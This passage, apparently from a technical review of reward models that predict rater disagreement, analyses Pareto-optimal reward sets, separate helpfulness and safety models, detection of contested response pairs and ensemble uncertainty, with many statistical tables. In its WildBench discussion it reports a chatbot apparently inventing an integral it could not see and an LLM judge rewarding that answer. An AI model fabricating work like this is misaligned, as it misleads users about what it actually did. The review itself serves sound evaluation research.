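In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran the same jailbreak test with a different method. They looked for a set of complete reward models, each fitting a different group of raters or a different criterion, instead of predicting a distribution for each response.

They started from the combined single-score model that Siththaranjan and colleagues had trained, and replaced only its last layer, using a population of 1,000 candidates. To choose a survivor, they went through the comparisons one at a time in random order, discarding every candidate that ranked the current comparison wrongly, until one was left. If all the remaining candidates got a comparison wrong, they kept them all and moved on. They repeated this with new random orders until they had refilled the population,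 then added a little random noise to the survivors. They ran the whole procedure for 100 rounds.

The order of the comparisons determines which ones a survivor must get right, so different orders produce different specialists. If the first comparisons happen to reward helpfulness, for example, the survivor will tend to favour helpfulness, and later comparisons that contradict it will have no effect. The method is named after Pareto optimality. A candidate is Pareto-optimal if no other candidate does at least as well on every comparison and better on at least one. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, if the raters make no mistakes, the best policy for each group of raters is Pareto-optimal with respect to everyone's comparisons.

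That proviso is serious for this dataset. If two judges agree only 63% of the time, many verdicts are close to arbitrary. A candidate can then survive by matching an arbitrary verdict that came early in the order, so some of the specialists may be fitted to noise.

The final score for each response, averaged over 100 reward models drawn from the last round, gave a jailbreak rate of 17.6% and a helpfulness accuracy of 66.1%. Scoring by the 10th percentile of the 100 models instead lowered the jailbreak rate to 15.0% and the accuracy to 65.7%. Averaging led to 33 harmful choices and the 10th percentile to 28, compared with 47 for the single-score model and 25 for the categorical model with its 1% quantile. With 187 pairs, the difference between the 10th percentile and the categorical model is too small to separate them.

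Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used the same pairs and starting model as the earlier experiment, and their figures for the other designs are identical to the original ones, so their result is not an independent replication. If the relabelled data or the choice of jailbreaks distorted the first experiment, it distorted theirs as well.

They also tested a Bayesian method, which samples many reward models in proportion to how well each fits the comparisons under the Bradley-Terry assumption. Using the 10th percentile of the samples instead of their average lowered the jailbreak rate only from 28.3% to 27.8%, a difference of a single pair, while helpfulness accuracy fell from 67.5% to 50.4%. So taking the low end of a spread is not enough by itself to avoid harmful answers. The samples vary because the data leave some doubt about which single ranking fits best, and that doubt evidently has little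 to do with harm. This counts against the idea that the categorical model improved through pessimism alone, although a badly calibrated set of samples might behave the same way.

The other result points in the opposite direction. The average over the Pareto-optimal set did better than the single-score model without any use of the low end, so most of this method's improvement came from how the researchers selected the reward models. The spread contributed another 5 pairs. (The improvement from 47 to 33 harmful choices is also less than two standard errors, so part of it may be luck.)

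A set of reward models has one clear advantage over a predicted distribution: each member keeps the same viewpoint from one response to the next. Suppose half the raters love responses A and B and the other half hate both. A distributional model will predict two peaks for each response, but it would predict the same peaks if the raters who love A were the ones who hate B. A set of reward models can represent the difference. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that this matters little when the aim is to judge how risky one answer is. It matters more when a system makes a sequence of decisions and treats one group badly each time.

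### Separate models for the two objectives

If the developer knows which criterion each judgment reflects, the simplest approach is to train a separate reward model for each criterion. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two reward models. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, and the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines. With two scores for the same response, a developer can see directly when it is both helpful and unsafe, and can decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

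Two reward models can also be used to measure how much their objectives conflict. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) counts how often two models rank a pair of responses in the same order. Models with unrelated objectives would agree about 50% of the time, and a lower rate means the objectives conflict. On dialogue, the reward models for different objectives disagreed systematically, so improving a chatbot on one usually made it worse on the other. On a summarisation task, they agreed close to 50% of the time. By the same measure, the helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models in the jailbreak test agreed on between 44% and 51% of the 187 pairs. Their objectives therefore look more unrelated than opposed on these prompts, which slightly weakens the claim that the prompts work by setting the two objectives against each other.

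Pooling the two criteria also causes problems other than jailbreaks. Tanwar and Atanasova used the original HH-RLHF labels, and their combined models still often did worse than the specialised ones. Of the cases that at least one specialised model got right, the combined models got only 62% right on the safety tasks and 57% on the helpfulness tasks. On the plainly dangerous requests, the combined models scored the refusal higher in only 42% of pairs. So a single-score model can favour harmful answers even when nobody has relabelled the data to create a conflict.

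It is somewhat surprising that the conflict appears here at all, since a reward model can predict the criterion from the prompt in the original data. Perhaps the smaller GPT-2 and SmolLM2 models behind these reward models are worse at predicting it than Llama-2-7B. HH-RLHF also has nearly three helpfulness comparisons for every harmlessness one, which may make a reward model trained on both favour compliance.

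To find the source of the interference, Tanwar and Atanasova ranked the neurons in each specialised model by how strongly they responded to that model's own kind of data. About half of the top-ranked neurons were the same for helpfulness and harmlessness, more than random selection would produce. Switching off these shared neurons in a combined model lowered its accuracy by 10 points on safety tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the neurons specific to one criterion lowered it by about 1 point or less. They then copied the shared neurons' activity from the specialised models into the combined one. On safety tasks, activity from the helpfulness model and activity from the harmlessness model usually pushed the combined model's results in opposite directions. This pattern hardly appeared on helpfulness tasks.

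The combined models' scores were also closer to zero than the specialised models' scores, even when the combined models ranked the responses correctly. In a single-score model, the conflict seems to appear as weaker preferences, which a developer could mistake for a sign that the responses are similar in quality.

Separate models still depend on which prompts the raters judged. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that, on pairs where the criterion didn't suit the prompt, a model with a shared body and a separate output for each criterion did much better than one that received the criterion as extra text. Training the shared body to ignore the type of prompt helped further. But none of these designs worked when the criterion always suited the prompt in training. A helpfulness model trained only on ordinary requests can't be trusted to score how helpful a dangerous answer is, and subtracting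 its score from a safety score carries the error into the result. Having some raters judge both criteria on the same prompts fixes this, but it costs more.

None of this is possible if the criterion was never recorded. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of raters who interpret the same instructions differently, so some are in effect judging helpfulness and others harmlessness without anyone knowing. A predicted spread would be most valuable in such cases, but HH-RLHF can't test this because Anthropic chose the two criteria in advance and told the raters which one to use.

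## How well predicted spread finds contested responses

When several people have judged the same responses, a researcher can compare the responses a reward model flags as contested with those on which people actually disagreed. Zhang and colleagues did this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Unlike in the HH-RLHF experiment, the raters all had the same instructions and still disagreed.

### Picking out diverging pairs

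Zhang and colleagues used the same set-up as for measuring score gaps, with models built from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 500 unseen test pairs per dataset. The task was to identify strongly diverging pairs, in which each response has at least one rater who significantly prefers it. On MultiPref they also tested two larger single-score models from other developers, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and Nemotron (70 billion). They left these two out of the HelpSteer2 test because both had trained on parts of that dataset.

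The measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen diverging pair gets a higher warning than a randomly chosen uncontested one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the warnings, which suits predicted spreads because Fang and colleagues proved that comparisons alone do not determine the spreads' overall scale.

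A single-score model doesn't predict a spread, so Zhang and colleagues used a small gap between the two responses' scores as the warning. The table also gives each model's accuracy, which is how often it gave the higher score to the response a rater preferred.

| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, single score | 0.494 | – | 65.1% | – |
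| Nemotron, single score | 0.400 | – | 63.8% | – |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 0.438 | 0.489 | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Squared error, combined ratings | – | 0.488 | – | 66.9% |
| Squared error, every rating | – | 0.481 | – | 67.5% |
| Mean and variance, original loss | 0.549 | 0.573 | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| Mean and variance, improved loss | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
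| Classifier over ratings | – | 0.648 | – | 65.9% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed the "original loss", which uses only wins and losses. The "improved loss" also uses ties and the strength of each preference.

Every model with a predicted spread did better than guessing, and every single-score model did worse. Zhang and colleagues accurately report an improvement of 0.16 over standard reward models, but those models score below 0.5, the level of guessing. Compared with guessing, the gain is 0.115 on MultiPref and 0.148 on HelpSteer2.

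The improved loss did not reduce accuracy. The model trained with the original loss was barely better than chance at choosing the preferred response in MultiPref, so its weak detection of contested responses may reflect a poor fit more than a bad design. On the pooled HH-RLHF data, which have roughly 15 times as many pairs, the same design was as accurate as a single-score model, so the original loss may need more data.

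All the models that predict a spread were trained on every rater's judgment of each pair, so these figures don't show how well they would work if trained on only one judgment per pair, which is what developers usually have.

### Why a single score does worse than guessing

A detector with no information should score about 0.5, so Nemotron's score of 0.400 means that its gaps carry information, but in the wrong direction. The likely reason is that when raters agree that two responses are equally good, a reward model tends to give them similar scores, and the detector treats the small gap as a sign of disagreement. Strongly diverging pairs tend to have larger gaps than these ties do.

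The score gaps support this explanation, because being good at spotting ties seems to make a model worse at this test. Nemotron recognised ties fairly well, with an average gap of 7.33 when raters agreed on a preference and 3.48 when they agreed on a tie, and it has the lowest AUROC. Skywork hardly distinguished the two cases, giving its preferred response an average 84% chance of winning where raters agreed on a preference and 76% where they agreed on a tie. Its AUROC of 0.494 is the highest of the single-score models on MultiPref.

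The explanation works only if ties are among the uncontested pairs, and the definition of that class isn't entirely clear. Zhang and colleagues describe it as "high-agreement preferences", a name that elsewhere in the paper covers pairs with an agreed winner and leaves out ties. But on HelpSteer2, the model trained on combined ratings had a smaller average gap for strongly diverging pairs than for pairs with an agreed winner. If those were the only two classes, a small gap should work slightly better than guessing. The model scored 0.488, which suggests that ties were included. (Averages can't settle the matter, since a few very large gaps could raise one of them.)

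Pairs that diverge less strongly make up about 28% of MultiPref, and a detector will have trouble telling them apart from the 11% that diverge strongly. If the test left out the less divergent pairs, it was easier than the task a developer would face.

Since Nemotron's gaps point the wrong way, a developer could reverse them and treat a large gap as the warning. That would give an AUROC of 0.600 on MultiPref, close to the 0.615 of the best model with a predicted spread. Choosing the direction after seeing the test results is a little unfair, but a developer could choose it on the 500 pairs that Zhang and colleagues set aside for tuning. Reversing the gaps would be nearly useless on HelpSteer2, where it gives the single-score models an AUROC of at most 0.519. Still, on MultiPref a good part of what the predicted spread detects may be that the two responses are very different, which a large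 gap between ordinary scores also detects.

This also casts some doubt on the formula that turns the predicted spread into a warning. The formula treats a small gap between the means as a sign of disagreement, as the single-score baseline does, and the baseline's results show that this is often wrong. Using the two spreads alone might work better.

### What an AUROC of 0.615 means in practice

A developer can't work out from an AUROC alone how many warnings will be right, because that also depends on how common diverging pairs are and how many false alarms the developer will accept. The following calculation is only illustrative and assumes that the warning scores for strongly diverging pairs and for all other pairs follow two normal curves of equal width.

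With that assumption, an AUROC of 0.615 puts the centres of the two curves 0.41 standard deviations apart. If the developer sets a threshold that falsely flags 10% of the other pairs, it lies 1.28 standard deviations above the centre of the curve for those pairs and 0.87 above the centre of the curve for diverging pairs. About 19% of the diverging pairs exceed it.

In 1,000 pairs like those in MultiPref, 110 would be strongly diverging. The detector would flag 21 of them, along with 89 of the other 890, so about one flag in five would be right. Flagging 110 pairs at random would find about 12 strongly diverging pairs.

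The table gives the same calculation for the other models, each at a 10% false alarm rate. The share of strongly diverging pairs used is 11% for MultiPref and 15% for HelpSteer2.

| Model and dataset | AUROC | Diverging pairs caught | Flags that are right | Right if flagged at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loss, MultiPref | 0.549 | 13% | 14% | 11% |
| Improved loss, MultiPref | 0.615 | 19% | 19% | 11% |
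| Original loss, HelpSteer2 | 0.573 | 15% | 21% | 15% |
| Improved loss, HelpSteer2 | 0.582 | 16% | 22% | 15% |
| Classifier, HelpSteer2 | 0.648 | 23% | 29% | 15% |

A stricter threshold doesn't help much. At a 1% false-alarm rate on MultiPref, the improved model would flag about 12 pairs in 1,000, and 3 of them would be strongly diverging. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the AUROC would have to be about 0.94 for half the flags to be right.

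If the 89 false alarms were spread evenly over the other pairs, 28 of them would be pairs that diverge less strongly, which a developer might also want to find. Counting those as correct, 45% of the flags would be right, but 39% of all pairs in MultiPref meet this looser standard, so the gain over random choice is small.

These figures are too low for a developer to discard flagged pairs, or train the chatbot differently on them, without further checks. They are more useful for deciding which pairs to buy extra ratings for. If a developer bought four more judgments, at a dollar each, for each of the 110 flagged pairs, it would spend about $21 per strongly diverging pair found, compared with $36 for pairs chosen at random.

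### How reliable the figures are

The test sets are small. About 55 of the 500 MultiPref pairs would be strongly diverging, so the AUROC of 0.615 has a standard error of roughly 0.04 and a 95% range of about 0.53 to 0.70. Over that range, the share of correct flags in the calculation above would be anywhere from 13% to 27%. The uncertainty is larger if the test left out ties and the pairs in between.

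We can be fairly confident that the predicted spread contains some information about disagreement, because all five AUROCs are above 0.5 and the best two are well above it. The ranking of the methods is less certain. On MultiPref, the improved loss beats the original by 0.066, which is only about one standard error if the two figures' errors are independent. The errors are probably somewhat correlated, since both models judged the same pairs, and that would make the difference a little more convincing. On HelpSteer2, the two losses differ by a negligible 0.009. The classifier beats the improved loss there by 0.066, which could also be luck, though the classifier had the advantage of training on the ratings of each response.

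The human judgments are noisy too. Suppose 30% of people strongly prefer response A, 30% strongly prefer B and the rest don't care. Four randomly chosen raters will include someone from each camp only 55% of the time, so a model that correctly flagged the pair as contested would be marked wrong the other 45% of the time. Rating mistakes can also make agreement look like disagreement. If everyone strongly prefers A but each rater has a 3% chance of clicking the wrong end of the scale, about 11% of such pairs will appear to be strongly diverging. Even a perfect predictor of people's opinions would therefore score well below 1 on this test, though it is hard to know how far below.

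### Counting peaks

Wang and colleagues tested their diffusion model on individual responses, using the unfiltered ratings from HelpSteer2. They compared how often the model's sampled scores clustered into separate peaks for responses with different amounts of disagreement among the human raters.

| Human ratings of the response | Several peaks, helpfulness | Several peaks, correctness |
|---|---|---|
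| Within one point of each other | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| Two or more points apart | 55.5% | 54.7% |
| Polarised, with both low and high ratings | 63.2% | 62.0% |

The model's outputs have several peaks more often when people disagree more, which is encouraging. The model trained on 569,000 responses, each scored on some of 19 attributes, but not on the repeated ratings in the test. It is therefore closer than Zhang and colleagues' models to what a developer without repeated ratings could train.

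But over a third of the responses that raters agreed about also had several predicted peaks. For helpfulness, 43% of responses in the dataset have ratings at least two points apart and 24% are polarised. If we apply the percentages in the table to these shares, about 45% of all responses would have several predicted peaks. A developer who looked only at those would find polarised responses 34% of the time instead of 24%. Under the same two-curve assumption as before, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.66 for finding polarised responses. The classifier's 0.648 is close to that, but it is for finding strongly diverging pairs.

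Some of the apparent false alarms may be real disagreements that didn't show up among only three to five raters. Others may come from how peaks are counted. The model draws 32 samples by default, so if it gives a distant rating level a probability of only 3%, at least one sample will land there 62% of the time. If a single stray sample is enough to count as a separate group, many outputs will have several peaks just by chance.

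Wang and colleagues also measured the distance between the model's predicted distribution and the distribution of human ratings, where lower is better. As a baseline, they used the dataset's overall distribution of ratings for every response.

| Quality rated | Measure of distance | Diffusion model | Fixed distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Wasserstein | 0.804 | 1.030 |
| Helpfulness | Jensen–Shannon | 0.215 | 0.231 |
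| Helpfulness | L1 | 0.907 | 1.012 |
| Correctness | Wasserstein | 0.846 | 1.019 |
| Correctness | Jensen–Shannon | 0.251 | 0.224 |
| Correctness | L1 | 1.006 | 0.994 |

The Wasserstein distance is the average distance, in rating points, that probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The other two measures compare the probabilities of each rating level separately, so they don't account for how close a wrong rating is to the right one. A model that predicts a 3 when everyone gave a 4 does fairly well on the Wasserstein distance and as badly as possible on L1.

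The diffusion model is better than the fixed distribution on all three measures for helpfulness. For correctness, the fixed distribution is better on two of the three, even though it ignores the response. The diffusion model seems to put its correctness predictions in roughly the right part of the scale but get the details of the distribution wrong. Wang and colleagues emphasise the Wasserstein result for correctness and don't discuss the other two.

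Even the better results don't show that the model predicts disagreement, because a model could reduce the Wasserstein distance just by telling good responses from bad ones, as a single-score model does. A more informative baseline would use the same spread for every response, centred on that response's predicted average. If the diffusion model beat that baseline, the improvement would have to come from the shape or width of its distributions.

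The absolute size of the distances is also hard to interpret with so few raters. For example, if 10% of people would give a response a 1, 20% a 2, 40% a 3, 20% a 4 and 10% a 5, a model that predicted these probabilities exactly would still have an average L1 distance of 0.93 from the distribution of ratings given by three randomly chosen people. The diffusion model's distance of 0.907 for helpfulness is therefore not as bad as it looks on a scale from 0 to 2.

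### The WildBench trial

Zhang and colleagues also tried their rating classifier on WildBench, a benchmark in which an LLM judge scores chatbots' answers to prompts from real users. They wanted to find prompts on which people would disagree, so that the benchmark's designers could examine and perhaps remove them. They ran the classifier on the responses of the five top-ranked chatbots, averaged its disagreement scores for each prompt, and read the 50 prompts with the highest averages, about 5% of the benchmark.

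On 21 of the 50 prompts (42%), some chatbots complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the complying response. Another 8 (16%) were underspecified. On six of these, a chatbot asked the user what they meant, and it lost on five. The classifier therefore found prompts where the benchmark penalises reasonable behaviour, which is useful whether or not people would disagree about the answers.

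The trial would have been much more informative if the researchers had also read 50 prompts that the classifier didn't flag, because we don't know how common these two problems are in WildBench as a whole. If they are just as common among the unflagged prompts, the classifier is no better than chance at finding them. That seems unlikely for refusals. Disputes over whether to comply account for only 4% of diverging pairs in HelpSteer2, far below the 42% among the flagged prompts, even allowing for the fact that five chatbots have more chances to refuse than two. But underspecified prompts account for 22% of diverging pairs in HelpSteer2, so 16% is no sign that the classifier is good at finding them.

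A sample of unflagged prompts would also help estimate how much disagreement the classifier missed. If 4% of the remaining 950 or so prompts led some chatbots to comply and others to refuse, the classifier would have missed about 38 prompts, and the 21 it found would be only about a third of the total. The researchers could have mixed the two samples and coded them without knowing which prompts the classifier had flagged, so that expecting disagreement would not lead them to find it.

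Assuming that none of the 50 had both problems, the remaining 21 flagged prompts are unexplained. Some may be contested for reasons of style, which Zhang and colleagues weren't looking for, and others may be false alarms. No panel rated the responses, so the trial shows what kinds of prompt the classifier flags but not whether people disagree about them.

In one of the three prompts with the highest warnings, the user linked to an image and asked the chatbot to evaluate the integral in it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet thanked the user for the image and worked through an integral, and the judge gave it 8 out of 10. GPT-4 Turbo explained that it couldn't view images and asked the user to type the expression, and the judge gave it 3. If Claude had only the link to go on, it presumably made up the integral. In that case, raters might well disagree about these answers, but only because some would miss that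 the integral was made up, so neither answer would be contested under the definition used here.

The other two prompts at the top of the list asked for a description of a person in a photo and for a violent, sexualised story about video game characters, and at least one chatbot refused each. The three prompts with the lowest warnings were about walkable cities, a student unhappy at university, and careers linking mining with renewable energy. A simple search for refusals in the five responses might have found many of the same prompts as the classifier, but Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the two.

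### Asking a language model

Developers could also skip the reward model and ask a language model how much people would disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on preferences from HelpSteer2, hate speech, and the emotions in online posts. They asked models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters what share of raters would choose a given label. If that share is p, the predicted variance is p(1 − p). They then measured how well the predicted variance correlated with the variance of the human labels.

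The best result on HelpSteer2 was a correlation of 0.23, so the predictions explained about 5% of the variation in how much people disagreed. It came from an ordinary chatbot model that wrote out its reasoning before answering. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt made the results on HelpSteer2 worse. Small models trained on HelpSteer2 labels had correlations of 0.003 and 0.020, which are close to zero. On hate speech, the best language model reached 0.46 and a small model trained on human labels reached 0.55, so disagreement can be partly predicted in some domains. Preferences between chatbot responses seem to be a particularly hard case.

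A correlation and an AUROC measure different things, so we can compare them only roughly. Under the two-curve assumption, with 15% of pairs strongly diverging, the classifier's AUROC of 0.648 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19. The reward model and the language model are therefore about equally weak on HelpSteer2, but the language model has the considerable advantage of needing no repeated ratings for training. Larger models also did better on HelpSteer2, so the much stronger models available now may well beat 0.23.

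Models trained to reason at length on problems with a single correct answer, such as mathematics and code, did worse than ordinary chatbot models on items where raters were closely split, winning only 18% of the matched comparisons. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the outputs on hate speech and emotions and found that these models mostly reasoned as if everyone would apply the rating guidelines the same way.

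None of the language models did well on the closely split HelpSteer2 pairs, though. Between a third and a half of the raters were in the minority on each pair, so a program that always predicted an even split would be off by at most 0.17. The best language model was off by 0.18 on average. The small trained models were off by about 0.1, but given their near-zero correlations, they had probably learned to predict a nearly even split for every pair.

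The way a developer asks for a prediction also matters. Ni and colleagues compared asking a model directly for a percentage with asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. Asking directly gave a better correlation in 95% of comparisons. Variation in a model's own answers is therefore a poor substitute for a direct estimate of how much people will disagree, and the same caution applies to running an LLM judge several times on one pair.

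### Sets of reward models and ordinary scores

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* presents a way to predict vote shares with several single-score models. If 75% of raters preferred A, then about 75% of the models, by weight, should score A higher. The researchers trained up to eight models in sequence from Llama-3-8B, fitting each one to the error left by the earlier ones. They used MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets, and measured the squared error of the predicted shares on new prompts.

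Sets of two to four models beat the best possible single deterministic model, which always picks the majority's choice and so predicts that every rater will agree. This is easy to do where raters often disagree. Predicting an even split has the same squared error as predicting unanimity on a 3–1 split (0.0625) and a lower error on a 2–2 split (0 instead of 0.25). Always predicting an even split beats the deterministic model if the majority's average share of the votes is below 75%. That share was 63% on MultiPref and 74% on HelpSteer2, so two models that contradicted each other on every pair, and therefore always predicted an even split, would have beaten the deterministic model on both datasets.

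The researchers checked that the models in each set rank responses differently, and their sets are surely better than a random model paired with its opposite. But they measured the average error in predicted vote shares, which doesn't establish how well a set would separate contested pairs from the rest. A near-even split among the models could be a warning sign, but when models are fitted to vote shares, such a split can reflect either firm division or indifference.

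A warning that a response is contested is more useful if ordinary reward scores are especially unreliable on such responses, and Jiang and colleagues offer some evidence that they are. They measured how closely the scores of six highly ranked reward models followed people's average ratings, with 25 ratings for each response. The correlation was clearly lower on the most disputed responses than on the full set, and they found the same for pairs of responses. The correlation for LLM judges was also lower on disputed responses.

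At least part of this drop is probably a statistical effect. If ratings of a response are spread evenly from 1 to 5, their average has to be 3, so the most disputed responses all have similar averages. Responses with similar averages are harder to rank, even if the model predicts each average just as accurately. For example, suppose a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 everywhere. The correlation will be 0.71 if the average ratings also have a standard deviation of 0.5, but 0.37 if the disputed responses' averages have a standard deviation of only 0.2. Also, the most disputed 2% of the 750 responses is only 15 responses, too few to estimate a correlation precisely. To show that reward models are worse at judging disputed responses, we would need to compare their performance on those responses with their performance on undisputed responses whose average ratings are equally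 close together.

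## When predicted spread and real disagreement come apart

The best detectors in these tests were only somewhat better than guessing. Small samples and noisy ratings explain part of this, but the step from a wide predicted spread to a contested response also relies on three assumptions that can fail:

- The training data determine how wide the spread is.
- The spread measures something separate from the response's quality.
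- The spread comes from differences between people, and not from gaps in what the model has learned.

A developer who also treats a narrow spread as a sign of agreement is assuming that disagreement about a response always shows up when people compare it with other responses.

### What comparisons leave open

A mean-and-variance model predicts a choice between responses a and b from the difference between their means, divided by √(σ² of a + σ² of b). Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every prediction unchanged, because the multiplier cancels. Adding a constant to all the means has no effect either. All these versions of the model have the same loss, so which one a developer gets depends partly on incidental details of training.

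Within one model, this doesn't change the order of responses from narrowest to widest, the explained share, r², or rankings by a low quantile. But it does make fixed thresholds unreliable. A rule that sends every response with a standard deviation above 1.5 to extra raters might flag a tenth of responses under one model and nearly all of them after retraining, even if both models predict the same choices. Flagging a fixed share of responses, such as the widest 5%, avoids this problem. A developer also can't compare average spreads from two separately trained models to see which dataset's raters disagreed more.

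A harder problem is that raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so the multiplier could differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose two prompts each have two responses, with means of 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 1. The model predicts that 76% of raters will choose the response with the higher mean. If it triples the means and standard deviations for one prompt, it still predicts 76%, but that prompt's responses now have spreads three times as wide as the other's, and r² rises from 0.20 to 0.23. The raters' choices therefore can't show how spreads compare across prompts, which a developer searching a whole dataset needs to know. In practice, one network handles all the prompts and presumably gives similar texts similar spreads, which limits the drift, but the raters' choices don't test whether it does.

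A single pair doesn't show which response is contested, because the formula contains only the sum of the two variances. If the means differ by 1, the response with the higher mean has a 67% chance of being preferred whether the standard deviations are 2 for a and 1 for b, 1 for a and 2 for b, or 1.58 for both.

Comparisons with other responses help, but a prompt needs at least four responses, and many raters for every pair. For n responses, the model has to estimate n means and n standard deviations. Since the constant and the multiplier are arbitrary, that leaves 2n − 2 unknowns. Comparing every pair gives n(n − 1)/2 win rates, so three responses give three win rates for four unknowns, and four responses give six of each. HelpSteer2 has two responses per prompt, and MultiPref has about two pairs per prompt, so a reward model trained on them must infer most of a response's spread from similar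 responses to other prompts.

Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, without information about the raters, no M-estimator can consistently estimate how much raters vary in the value they place on one response over another. An M-estimator fits a model by minimising an average loss over the data, as ordinary reward-model training does. A mean-and-variance model still outputs an estimate of this variation, but only because it assumes that judgments follow bell curves.

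In the categorical design, even the order of responses by spread depends on an arbitrary choice. The ten values always run from 0 to 1, but the spacing between them is a convention. Suppose response X has half its probability on the lowest value and half on the fourth, while response Y has half on the seventh and half on the tenth. With even spacing, both have the same standard deviation. If the developer made the gaps between the top four values twice as large as the others, Y's standard deviation would be twice X's, and no predicted choice would change.

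### Fixing the scale with two thresholds

The two quality labels that Fang and colleagues add for each response are meant to repair this. The shares of judgments that clear the low bar and the high bar determine both numbers:

σ = (high bar − low bar) / (z of low − z of high)

μ = low bar + σ × z of low

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve with the given share of the area to its left. Suppose the bars are at 2 and 4, with 93% of judgments above the low bar and 31% above the high one. The z values are about 1.5 and −0.5, so σ is 2 / 2 = 1 and μ is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. Because this works for each response separately, it determines the scale for every prompt and shows which response in a pair has the wider spread. The bars shouldn't be so close together that the two shares are nearly the same, or so extreme that almost every response falls on one side.

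In a simulation where the true means and spreads were known, a model trained with these labels recovered both, while an ordinary mean-and-variance model did not. The model trained with these labels still did clearly better when the researchers corrupted 40% of the labels. But each simulated label was based on a judgment drawn at random from the response's true distribution, so labels for contested responses were less predictable.

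The labels for real responses came instead from the single scores of a Skywork reward model or of DeepSeek language models, so a response that divides people got one fixed position on the scale. These labels fix the scale to that of another model's scores. The proof would apply more directly if several people placed each response on the scale, and the individual ratings in HelpSteer2 already make that possible.

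*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* uses known margins to fix the scale. It rightly does not assume that this scale measures noise in the raters' labels, because disagreement can also come from unclear tasks or legitimate differences in preference.

### Spread and quality

Fang and colleagues also found that the predicted mean and spread were strongly correlated in an ordinary mean-and-variance model, which they trained on HelpSteer2 starting from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Adding the two-threshold labels weakened the correlation.

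A strong correlation between the mean and the spread makes the spread much less useful. If the standard deviation were always 3 minus half the mean, for example, sorting responses from largest spread to smallest would just sort them from worst to best. The 1% quantile would also rank them in the same order as the mean.

The researchers attribute the correlation between means and standard deviations to the missing scale, but their proof doesn't quite support this. Adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all means and standard deviations by one positive number, leaves the correlation unchanged. Using different multipliers for different prompts could produce it. Suppose the responses to one prompt have means of 2 and 3 and standard deviations of 1, and those to another have means of 6 and 9 and standard deviations of 3. The correlation across the four responses is 0.91, although the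 model predicts the same choices for both prompts.

Some of the correlation may also be real. On a scale from 1 to 5, a response with an average rating of 3 can have a standard deviation as high as 2, but one with an average of 4.5 can't exceed 1.32. Raters may also disagree less about very good responses. So a weaker correlation doesn't prove that the predicted spread is better. A natural check would be to compare the model's spreads with the spread of the repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2, but the experiments on real data instead measure how well the models predict choices and how good the resulting chatbots are.

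The two-threshold models did often predict choices better. After training on MultiPref, the ordinary mean-and-variance model scored 73.2% on RewardBench, and the two-threshold model trained with Skywork labels scored 82.1%. But the Skywork model that supplied the labels scores 93.1% on RewardBench, so the two-threshold model may have improved by learning from a better model. A Bradley-Terry model trained with the same labels would have been a useful control. On the PPE-P benchmark, the labels lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.3%.

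### Disagreement and lack of data

A reward model's prediction of how people will judge a response may be uncertain because people disagree about the response, or because the training data contained too few similar responses. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. More data of the same kind reduces only the epistemic uncertainty.

The usual way to measure ignorance is to train several reward models on the same data, called an ensemble, and see how much their scores differ. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods, describes a version that needs less compute, in which several small networks share one language model and start from different random weights. The average of their scores is the reward, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty. Training also pulls each network towards its own starting point, to keep the networks different,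 and pulls all scores towards zero. Without the pull towards zero, one network might score two responses 3 and 2 while another scores them 13 and 12. Both would rank the first response higher by the same margin, but the standard deviation for each response would be 7.1.

Suppose three models predict the share of raters who will prefer response A. If all three predict 50%, their predictions agree that raters are evenly split. If they predict 5%, 50% and 95%, their predictions conflict. The average prediction is 50% and the variance of a single vote is 0.25 either way, so neither number distinguishes the two cases. In the first case, all of the variance comes from the predicted split among raters. In the second, 0.135 comes from differences between the models and 0.115 from the split among raters that each model predicts, on average.

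*RewardUQ* assigns all the raters' noise to the comparison step. Each response has one true score, and the vote is a random draw whose odds depend on the gap between scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Uncertainty about a score therefore comes only from lack of data. If thousands of raters split evenly over two responses, an ensemble will predict a gap of zero with very little spread, whether the raters are indifferent or firmly opposed. This assumption is reasonable for the paper's purpose of finding where a reward model needs more data, but it means that an "uncertainty-aware" reward model may not be designed to detect contested responses. The paper contrasts this approach with models that put Gaussian noise in the scores themselves, as the mean-and-variance design does.

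Ensembles can also vary a lot where people have no reason to disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) reports that ten reward models with the same settings and training data gave widely varying scores to an answer that correctly named Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster as the creators of Superman. Some of that variation may be meaningless, since each model could have added its own constant to every score. Variation in the score difference between two answers would be better evidence.

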